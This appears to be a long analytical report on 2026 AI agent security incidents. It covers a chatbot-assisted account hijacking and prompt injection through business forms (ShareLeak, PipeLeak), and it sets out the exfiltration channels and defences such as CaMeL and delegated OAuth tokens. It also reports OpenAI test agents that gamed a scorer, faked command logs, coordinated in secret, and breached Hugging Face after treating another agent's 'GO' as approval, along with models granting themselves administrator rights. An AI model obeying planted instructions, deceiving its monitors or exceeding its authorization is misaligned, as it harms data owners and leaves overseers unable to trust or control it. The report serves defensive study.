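The claim about 2FA is almost certainly wrong. Meta had told state officials more than three weeks earlier that attackers could log in only where the owner had not turned 2FA on. Some early coverage, including Quartz (2026) and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, reported a bypass, possibly because attackers could request resets for protected accounts, though they couldn't get into them. But the Reuters analysis that Straiker cites, as the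 Miami Herald carried it, doesn't mention 2FA or give a number of accounts, and it appeared on 3 June, two days before Meta's letters. The figure of "more than 20,000" is also based on Meta's upper bound, not on a count of hijacked accounts.

Straiker's use of "manipulated" is more defensible, because it fairly summarizes what Reuters reported, although Meta disputes it. Straiker's wider argument, that the breach is an example of a risk that "deterministic controls were never built to govern", is harder to defend. Deterministic controls always give the same answer to the same input, and comparing two email addresses is one of the simplest. If Meta's explanation is right, the attackers succeeded because that control didn't work.

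### What an agent security product could have caught

Testing before launch had the best chance of catching the flaw. Straiker and its competitors sell adversarial testing, in which testers attack an agent before it is released to the public. A tester who asked for a reset on somebody else's account, with a new email address, would probably have found the flaw within minutes. The test would have had to run against the real recovery system, because a mock-up might have included the check that the real one lacked. Meta's own testers could have run this test without buying a product.

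A runtime enforcement product could have stopped the resets, but only if it had access to the address on file and a rule against sending reset links to any other address. It would then be doing the check that the account system lacked. That is worth having as a backstop, though anyone who thought to write the rule could have tested the account system for the same check. A filter that looks for hostile text would probably not have flagged a polite request for help.

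Monitoring might have shortened the six weeks. If attackers took over all 20,225 accounts, they averaged about 450 a day. Whether that would stand out depends on how many genuine resets Instagram handles, which Meta hasn't disclosed. A reset sent to a new address and followed by a change of username is a suspicious pattern, and ordinary fraud detection could look for it.

None of these products could have repaired the recovery system. Only Meta could make it reject an address that didn't belong to the account. Until Meta did, any other form or program that used the same faulty code might have exposed the same accounts, even if one of these products had been guarding the chatbot. Meta says it is now reviewing similar recovery flows across its other platforms.

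## Copilot Studio and Agentforce: instructions hidden in business documents

The Instagram attackers put their request to Meta's assistant directly, but in an indirect prompt injection the attacker leaves text for the agent to read later. On 15 April 2026, the startup Capsule Security published two demonstrations of this kind of attack, ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and PipeLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce. Companies use both products to build agents that work on their own business data, and in both demonstrations the attacker submitted the text through a public form.

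### ShareLeak

A company can set a Copilot Studio agent to start work whenever someone submits a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files and lists. Capsule put instructions for the agent in the form's comment field, formatted to look like a system message. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Copilot Studio added the comment directly to the agent's standing instructions. The agent then searched the SharePoint lists it could reach and emailed customer records to an outside address through Outlook. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported that the records could include names, addresses and phone numbers.

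Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. Data loss prevention software, which companies use to catch sensitive material on its way out, did not react because the agent had permission to send email through Outlook.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft's public notice is a short entry in the CVE register of software flaws, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). It says the flaw let an attacker with no account view sensitive information over the network, and rates it 7.5 out of 10, or "high". Capsule's launch announcement, published in Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior*, calls the flaw "critical", a label that normally starts at 9.

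Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers. The notice doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. Researchers who carried out a different attack on Copilot Studio in 2025 tested Microsoft's repair and concluded, in a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that it was mainly a filter that recognised their particular text. If Microsoft repaired ShareLeak the same way, other wordings could still work. VentureBeat's article reports no successful attack after the January patch, although its headline might suggest that the patch failed.

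No one has reported a real victim either. On 24 January the US cyber agency CISA added a note to Microsoft's entry saying it knew of no exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft would have looked like an agent sending an ordinary email. VentureBeat advises companies to check their logs for the weeks between the flaw's discovery and the patch, but the flaw presumably existed before Capsule found it.

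### PipeLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers and prospects. Many put a form on their website that turns each enquiry into a record called a lead. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) noted that the form accepted any text from people who had not logged in. Capsule used it to submit a lead containing instructions.

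The planted instructions took effect when an employee asked the agent to review the lead. The agent treated them as part of the job, looked up other leads with a standard function and emailed those leads out. The employee saw no sign that the agent had sent any data. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that his team found no limit on how much the agent would send.

Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the way the data left "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person's approval. Paz objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". That is a fair objection to approving everything, but customers could require approval for only some actions. A salesperson could let the agent look up leads freely and approve only emails to unfamiliar addresses, which would have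 stopped this attack if she read what she was approving.

Capsule's complaint about the default settings is stronger. According to its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce made confirmation the default for a series of standard Agentforce actions in August 2025 to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The ten it named include resetting a password and cancelling an order, but not sending an email. Salesforce left customers to set confirmation for their custom actions. As of July 2026, its advisories page had no entry on PipeLeak. In a later statement carried by Claw Times, Salesforce said it had fixed the problem and now required confirmation by default for email actions. If so, Salesforce has accepted Capsule's view of the defaults.

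### Six leaks in eighteen months

Both flaws resembled earlier ones. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that attackers could exploit by emailing a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches an employee's mail and files. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and fixed them before Aim published its findings in June, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, the security company Noma showed that an Agentforce lead form could leak data to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted after its registration had lapsed. Anyone could have bought the domain for $5, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

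Two more disclosures followed ShareLeak and PipeLeak. In September 2026 the startup Zenity published SalesBleed, which again began with a lead form (Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). In December the team behind EchoLeak, by then at Cato Networks, published ReLeak, three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot (Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

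| Disclosure | Where the attacker's text arrived | How the data left | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft, June 2025) | Email | A web address with the data inside it | Microsoft fixed it at the second attempt |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce, September 2025) | Lead form | A request to a lapsed but trusted domain | Salesforce enforced a list of trusted web addresses |
| ShareLeak (Microsoft, April 2026) | SharePoint form | Outlook email | Microsoft patched its servers and gave no details |
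| PipeLeak (Salesforce, April 2026) | Lead form | Email sent by the agent | Salesforce reportedly made confirmation the default |
| SalesBleed (Salesforce, September 2026) | Lead form | DNS, the lookups that find a website's network address | Salesforce fixed the bypass of its web address controls |
| ReLeak (Microsoft, December 2026) | Email | Images, generated documents and a code sandbox | Microsoft issued three patches |

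The known repairs mostly blocked ways of getting data out. Salesforce blocked untrusted web addresses, but Capsule's attack sent data out by email instead. Zenity then bypassed the web address controls with DNS lookups, which a computer may make just to locate a site. Attackers could still send the agent hidden instructions because it is meant to read enquiries from strangers.

The researchers found these flaws in products from two of the largest software companies, which had specialists working on the problem and more than a year's warning. Smaller companies that build their own agents probably do no better. However, Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and all six cases are demonstrations by security firms, most of which have products or services to sell. Capsule, for example, announced its $7 million seed round the day it published its findings.

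### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Microsoft filed ShareLeak under command injection, an old category of flaw in which a program builds a command using text from an untrusted source. The best-known related flaw is database injection. For example, a website might look up a customer by inserting the name she types into a database command. Certain characters, such as a quotation mark, mark where the name ends and the command resumes, so someone who types them can add commands of his own.

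Programmers have a structural fix for this, the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database interprets that command. The program then supplies the name, which the database treats only as a value to put in the blank, never as a command. If programmers use this fix everywhere, it works whatever the customer types, and nobody has to recognise a malicious name.

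A language model has no such blank and receives the company's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's comment as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. It uses all of them to predict what comes next. Software can mark which part came from whom, and developers train models to give the company's part more weight. But the model processes those markers along with the rest of the text, and the training makes it less likely to obey a stranger without ruling that out. Carter Rees of the company Reputation told VentureBeat that a model cannot inherently tell trusted instructions from untrusted data, and called the result a confused deputy.

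ShareLeak also involved an ordinary software fault, in that Copilot Studio accepted a comment formatted to look like a system message. A program can prevent this by removing or disabling the characters that mark system messages, but a plain sentence in the comment field would still reach the model, which might act on it.

The company can't tell the model to ignore all instructions in a form, because some are legitimate. A prospect who writes "please call after Tuesday" is giving an instruction that a useful sales agent should follow. Unlike a database storing a name, the model has to judge from the text whether a sentence is a reasonable request or an attack, based on what it asks for and who is asking.

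Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, compared EchoLeak to design flaws that had caused "20, 30 years of suffering" in older software. The comparison is fair about the damage but may be too hopeful about the remedy, since programmers knew how to prevent database injection long before they did so.

### How far a filter helps

Most companies respond with a filter, usually a second model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Microsoft has one for Copilot, and both EchoLeak and ReLeak got past it. Many published filters that did well against a fixed list of attacks failed when researchers designed new attacks to beat each specific filter.

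Even a filter that rarely fails may not be enough, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a filter that stops 99% of attempts, *p* is 0.01, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63%. A filter that stops 99.9% would reduce that to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would raise it back to about 63%. A public form is free to fill in, and a program can submit it repeatedly. Cato's team used AI agents to write and test its attacks on Copilot.

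Real attempts are not independent, and published tests show how much this matters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the model PocketOS was using, reports tests against Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Given 200 attempts, Shade succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the scenarios. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut that to 57.1%. In coding tasks, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

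If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would have been practically certain to produce at least one success in every scenario. Some scenarios had none, so attacks must have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded often in others. A company can therefore learn little from the average about its own agent, which may be as hard to attack as the coding tasks or as easy as the most vulnerable of the other scenarios. The figures also cover only one model at one time, and an agent built in Copilot Studio or Agentforce may use a different model, different filters and different tools.

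Filters can also fail for simpler reasons. Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026, worked on the consumer version of Copilot partly because the protection against data leaks applied only to the first request, so repeating the request bypassed it (The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026)). In the ShareLeak tests, the detector flagged the attack, but the email was still sent.

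A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate text. If a company receives 10,000 enquiries a month and the filter wrongly rejects 1%, the company loses 100 possible customers or pays someone to read 100 rejected forms. A filter is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and makes the others work harder. But a company shouldn't give an agent access that would be safe only if the filter never failed.

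### Keeping three things apart

One alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and to build the agent so that this does little harm. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and can send information out. An injection can make such an agent leak private data, but the company can prevent leaks through that agent by removing any one of the three.

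The agent in PipeLeak could send email, read other leads' records and take in free text from strangers. Salesforce's customers could remove any one of these abilities. Without email, the agent would review leads and write its findings into the CRM for a salesperson to act on. If it could see only the lead it was processing, a stranger could extract only what he had typed in himself. Customers could also withhold strangers' free text and give the agent only a few fixed fields, such as a postcode and a product chosen from a menu.

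Each of these restrictions makes the agent less useful. Without email, it can't answer the enquiry, and without other records, it can't check whether the enquirer's company is already a customer. With only fixed fields, it can't read what the enquirer wants, which was probably the reason for buying a language model. VentureBeat notes that most agents in production have all three elements because the combination makes them useful.

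A milder rule might let the agent send email only within the company, or only to the person who filled in the form. The second option wouldn't have stopped a theft like PipeLeak, because the attacker fills in the form and can give his own address. Splitting the work between two agents can fail too, because if one reads the form and passes a free-text summary to another that has the customer records, the summary can include the attacker's instructions.

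Removing an agent's ways of sending data out is also harder than it looks. ReLeak used image loading and Word file previews, which Copilot's developers may not have thought of as ways to send a message. A company that buys an agent platform has no practical way to find every such channel by itself. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that another leak, which Microsoft patched in 2026, extended to anything the victim had permission to open. Limiting the private data may therefore be the most dependable of the three options, because the company can at least see and change what the agent is allowed to read.

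The rule applies only to leaks. An agent with no way to send anything out can still delete records or cancel orders on a stranger's instructions.

### Fixing the plan before reading

A second approach lets the agent keep its access to data and email but prevents text from strangers from determining its actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed such a system, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

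Suppose a sales manager asks the agent to summarise today's leads and email the summary to her team. In CaMeL, one model receives only her request. It writes a short program that fetches today's leads, extracts what each person wants, puts the results in a summary and sends it to the team's address. A second model does the extracting, but it has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If a lead contains an instruction to fetch every customer record and send them all elsewhere, the instruction may completely control the second model's output, but it can't add those steps to the program.

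A fixed plan isn't enough. If the manager had asked the agent to reply to each lead, the plan would include emailing addresses that strangers supplied, and an attacker could try to influence the replies' contents. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before every action. A policy can forbid sending one customer's details to another's address. The labels work like Hardy's capabilities, because the permission travels with the data.

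This is the closest thing to a parameterised query that anyone has proposed for agents, and it doesn't need to recognise an attack either. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest, but the benchmark's tasks may suit advance planning better than much office work does. An agent can't plan its steps beforehand if it must read an email to learn what the job is. Companies buy support agents for this kind of work, such as a request to "deal with whatever these customers need".

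Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. When a policy doesn't cover a case, the system has to refuse or ask a person, who may approve the request by reflex. CaMeL doesn't protect the content of the answer. A stranger who fools the second model can still plant a false statement in the manager's summary, and she may act on it. These drawbacks seem acceptable for an agent that does the same few jobs every day, such as sorting leads or matching invoices. They would be much greater for a general assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

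### Success in tests and success in the world

Companies that sell adversarial testing, such as Straiker, publish the share of their test attacks that succeed. Buyers and investors can easily mistake this figure for the chance that an agent will suffer an attack. In a test, an attack is certain, and the testers choose the target, often know how it works, may try as many times as they like, and may count it as a success if the model merely says something it shouldn't.

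The rate of real incidents depends on how many agents are running, how many of them are attacked, how often an attack succeeds and how often a successful attack does harm. A test estimates at most how often an attack succeeds, and only for the agents and attacks tested. If testers broke into 80 out of 100 agents, there could still have been no real break-ins among them because no criminal had tried, or many that went unnoticed because a leak by email looks ordinary in the logs.

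The two kinds of number also get mixed up after publication. The AI-generated summary of *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls Capsule's findings "incidents", although Capsule was the only known attacker. Incident counts based on such entries will rise when more researchers look for prompt injection.

A test result is more useful for comparing the same agent before and after a change. If the same testers, making the same number of attempts, succeed half as often after a company removes its agent's access to outside email, the change probably helped. Buyers should ask how many attempts were made, whether the attacker adapted to the defence, and what counted as a success, since the Opus 4.6 results range from zero to 78.6% depending on the task and the number of attempts.

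## The 2026 breaches by AI laboratories' own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Like the PocketOS agent, they went beyond what they were authorized to do while working on a task, but they did so for days, in large numbers and on another company's systems. No outsider had planted instructions for them. Vendors now cite the breach when they sell agent security to ordinary companies, whose agents mostly do much less risky work.

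### The test and the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran the exercises in sandboxes that it had meant to cut off from the internet. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

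The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its exercises were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal service they shared, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. Weaknesses in the same service also let them reach the internet.

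The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

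Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials for other systems and copied four private code repositories. They started with logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet.

The 700 agents were at most a few percent of those launched. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Most of these were already looking for ways to cheat, so they weren't typical, though contact with the others probably also influenced them.

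### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. On 16 July it disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). They first tried to analyse the logs with a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked the request, so they used an open Chinese model.

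Hugging Face was also lucky. Early on 12 July, a day before it shut the intruders out, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, and within about five hours agents there had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. On 20 July investigators linked this activity to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

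OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a previous message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but decided the run could continue. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not understood that agents were communicating through it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, which seems fair. More alerts would not have helped much in June, because the staff who investigated the alert let the run continue.

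### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Fortune (2026) had explained the attack in late July as an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI's technical report still emphasizes the search for solutions.

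OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. The two explanations overlap because in both, the agents were trying to pass by cheating. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that many agents kept attacking after they had the flag.

The evidence for this motive is better than the "confession" in the PocketOS case, because the investigators read reasoning that the models had generated before acting. They had about 1,300 transcripts but spent only six days on site, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the material. They caught it making errors and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

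The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command it ran, apparently as a small test of how to deceive the scorer. A company that plans to rely on an agent's logs should therefore keep them where the agent can't change them.

In much of their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another noted that its task didn't permit harm to real systems and paused, but carried on when a different agent posted the word "GO". It treated this as authorization, though nobody with authority had approved anything. OpenAI concedes that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. When companies let several agents work together, a message from one agent can redirect another, just as text in a stranger's web form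 can.

### Anthropic and the other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its test records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic counted six such runs out of 141,006, four of which affected the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the cause was a misconfigured test environment run by another company, and the models' cyber safeguards were off.

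These cases look less like deliberate overreach than the Hugging Face attack does. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes this and attacks a real server is mistaken about where it is. One case is harder to excuse. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress quotes Anthropic's admission that its Mythos 5 model had correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment were real. The model then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" and went ahead. According to the letter, the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months.

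In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access for this test. Other cases in 2026 included test incidents involving Google's Gemini and Meta, and an OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

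OpenAI has since isolated its tests more tightly. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to stop and report a broken task rather than look for a workaround.

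ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned new rules for outside testers. Anthropic later conceded that its audits before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It has added a test that uses a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after spending weeks studying the incident, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitor, since it addresses the mistake that staff made in June.

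### How far this carries over to ordinary companies

Unlike the laboratories' agents, an agent that handles invoices hasn't been asked to hack anything, probably works for minutes rather than days, and doesn't share a network with thousands of other agents stuck on impossible exercises. It also usually runs with at least some of the safeguards that the laboratories had turned off.

Those safeguards may make a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is OpenAI's own figure, from a test it built after the breach. Even if the figure is accurate, a hundredfold cut would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and a single agent found the exposed logins and shared them.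 A company that builds its own agent on OpenAI's models also writes its own instructions and surrounding software, so it may not get the same protection.

Wijk and colleagues think the cyber filters that OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But such filters are designed to detect hacking, so they would be much less likely to stop an agent that deletes a database with a valid token, as happened at PocketOS, or pays the same invoice twice.

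Two smaller incidents in OpenAI's technical report are more relevant to most companies than the breach itself, because they began with ordinary office work. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to break into an internal service to reach them. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

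Companies often set tasks that turn out to be impossible. Suppose an agent has to match every invoice to a purchase order and one order is missing. It should report the gap. A very persistent agent might instead search folders it has no reason to open, use a password it finds there, or create the missing order itself. Whether it can do so depends on its access. How often it would try is unknown, and the laboratories' figures don't provide an estimate. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but all the runs were hacking exercises, and that rate depends on how many used the faulty environment. OpenAI's figure of 700 depends on how many exercises were impossible and how long OpenAI let the agents work.

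In OpenAI's tests, agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they had more room to reason. Companies can address these conditions without a special product by capping how long an agent works on one job and giving it an easy way to report that it is stuck.

### The breach and Zenity's funding

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the agent security startup Zenity announced a $125 million funding round. *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (Dina, 2026) says the round came in the week OpenAI's agents "broke out and hacked another company", although the attack had happened three weeks earlier. *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, calling the breach "an industry-defining moment".

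The timing is weak evidence that the breach caused the investment. Funding rounds of this size usually take longer than 13 days to arrange, so the talks probably began before the disclosure. Zenity had already raised $38 million to secure agents in October 2024, 21 months before the attack (Zenity, 2024). Kliger told Calcalist that revenue had tripled in each of the past two years (*Zenity raises $125 million Series C*). No outsider has confirmed this, but such growth would give investors a reason to fund the company regardless of the breach. Zenity (2026) attributed the round to growing demand from businesses, and the backers Gordon quotes talk about the spread of agents and don't mention Hugging Face. The breach could still have hurried a hesitant investor or raised the price, but nobody has published the terms under discussion before 21 July.

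It is also unclear how much Zenity's product would have helped. It monitors the agents a customer runs, but somebody else's agents attacked Hugging Face, which therefore needed ordinary defences against intruders. OpenAI could have used a tool that watches and blocks agents, but it already had its own monitors and had not applied them to these tests.

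## Giving agents their own identities and narrower permissions

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token that the company's founder had created for another job. A company can guard against such accidents by giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that cover one job and expire soon afterwards. Existing standards can handle one agent working for one person inside one company, but they handle chains of agents much less well.

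### From sign-in to the finance system

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to prepare her expense report. The agent needs a credential to create a draft in the company's finance system. The standard RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), describes how a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next system it has to call. Its examples involve ordinary servers, but the procedure also works for an agent.

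Ruth starts her day by signing in to the company's authorization server, the system that checks identities and issues tokens. The server issues a token that identifies her. When she asks for the report, the agent sends the server two tokens, Ruth's and one that proves the agent's own identity. It also names the system it wants to use and the permission it wants. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy. Ruth's token can itself name an agent that may act for her, which gives the server grounds to refuse any other. If the request passes, the server issues a new token, which in simplified form might look like this:

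```
{
  "sub":   "ruth",
  "act":   { "sub": "expense-agent" },
  "aud":   "finance-system",
  "scope": "expenses:draft",
  "exp":   "10:15"
}
```

The subject ("sub") is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor ("act") is the agent. The audience ("aud") is the only system that should accept the token. The scope lets the agent draft expense reports but not approve or pay them. The last line is the expiry time, which a real token gives as a count of seconds. The server normally signs the token so that the finance system can detect any change to it.

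The finance system then checks the signature, the audience, the time and the scope. It also has to check that the report belongs to Ruth, because the token doesn't prove that. Instagram's account recovery failed because it lacked a similar check.

The agent could also have sent only Ruth's token. The server would then issue a token that names only her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the finance system can't tell the agent from Ruth. The permissions can be just as narrow, but the log would show only Ruth, as it would with a borrowed login. If the agent sends its own token along with Ruth's, the server can record a delegation, in which the agent keeps a separate identity. The standard allows both impersonation and delegation, so a buyer who knows only that a product supports token exchange can't tell whether its logs will name the agent.

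### When the agent calls another agent

Ruth's receipts are photographs, so the expense agent calls a second agent, which reads receipts and attaches the amounts to her draft. The receipt agent can exchange the token it received with that call for one that the finance system will accept. The authorization server can record both agents in it:

```
{
  "sub":   "ruth",
  "act":   { "sub": "receipt-agent",
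             "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" } },
  "aud":   "finance-system",
  "scope": "receipts:attach",
  "exp":   "10:08"
}
```

The outer actor is the agent now at work, and the inner actor is the agent that called it. This token also permits less than the first and expires sooner. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats such narrowing as the defining rule of delegation, since it stops an agent further down the chain from doing anything the person at the start didn't authorize. Token exchange allows narrowing but doesn't require it, so each company must decide whether to enforce it.

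A company that skips all this might give the receipt agent a permanent account in the finance system. If the agent then reads a 48-dollar taxi receipt as 4,800 dollars, the log shows that the receipt agent entered the amount, but not that it was working for Ruth or that the expense agent had called it. If the company's invoice and travel agents use the same receipt agent, an auditor has to compare times across several logs to work out which one called it. The finance system also can't check whether the request came from someone entitled to change Ruth's report, so this is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which anyone who can call the receipt agent can use its access.

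A missing record that is only a nuisance for a taxi fare can put a lender in breach of the law. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a live system in which agents checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. American law entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, but when one agent relied on another's results, the record no longer showed clearly who had made the decision. An internal audit also found logs of the agents' tool calls that nobody could match to the cases they concerned.

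Even with a complete chain, the finance system can't refuse a request on the grounds that the chain began with an untrusted agent. The standard requires the system to base its decision on the user and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as information only. The chain also records which agent called which but not what each request contained, so Ruth's company would need the agents' messages as well to find out how 48 became 4,800.

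Software from different makers may not record the chain in the same way. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that existing specifications define no consistent format for the actor across different kinds of token, so companies have to rely on proprietary conventions. The draft proposes a common format that separates the registered software, the person who gave permission and the agent using that permission. It is an individual proposal, not an agreed standard.

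### Compared with a shared key

Many companies give several programs the same key to the finance system. If the expense agent, the receipt agent and a nightly reporting script all use it, the log can't show which of them took a given action, or whether it was someone who had stolen the key.

To cut off a misbehaving expense agent, the company has to cancel the shared key, which also stops the receipt agent and the script. Staff then have to install a new key everywhere the old one was, so they have a good reason to delay the cancellation. If each program has its own identity, the company can disable one and leave the others running.

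The harm from a leaked credential depends on what it opens and for how long. A shared key might open every employee's expenses until somebody notices the theft. Ruth's token would let a thief draft reports in her name until 10:15. Until then, it works for whoever presents it, which makes it a bearer token. NIST points to a further protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the agent to prove with each request that it holds a private key. A stolen token is useless without that key. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

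Delegated tokens can be hard to revoke. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If a thief takes Ruth's laptop and the company ends her session at 10:05, the agent's token may keep working until 10:15 unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. A short token lifetime is more dependable protection than revocation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop listed revocation among the areas needing more attention. An agent can reach many connected services, so isolating one machine may not contain it.

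### How an agent proves what it is

This assumes that the expense agent can prove its own identity to the authorization server. If it does so with a password in a configuration file, the company has only moved the stray secret elsewhere.

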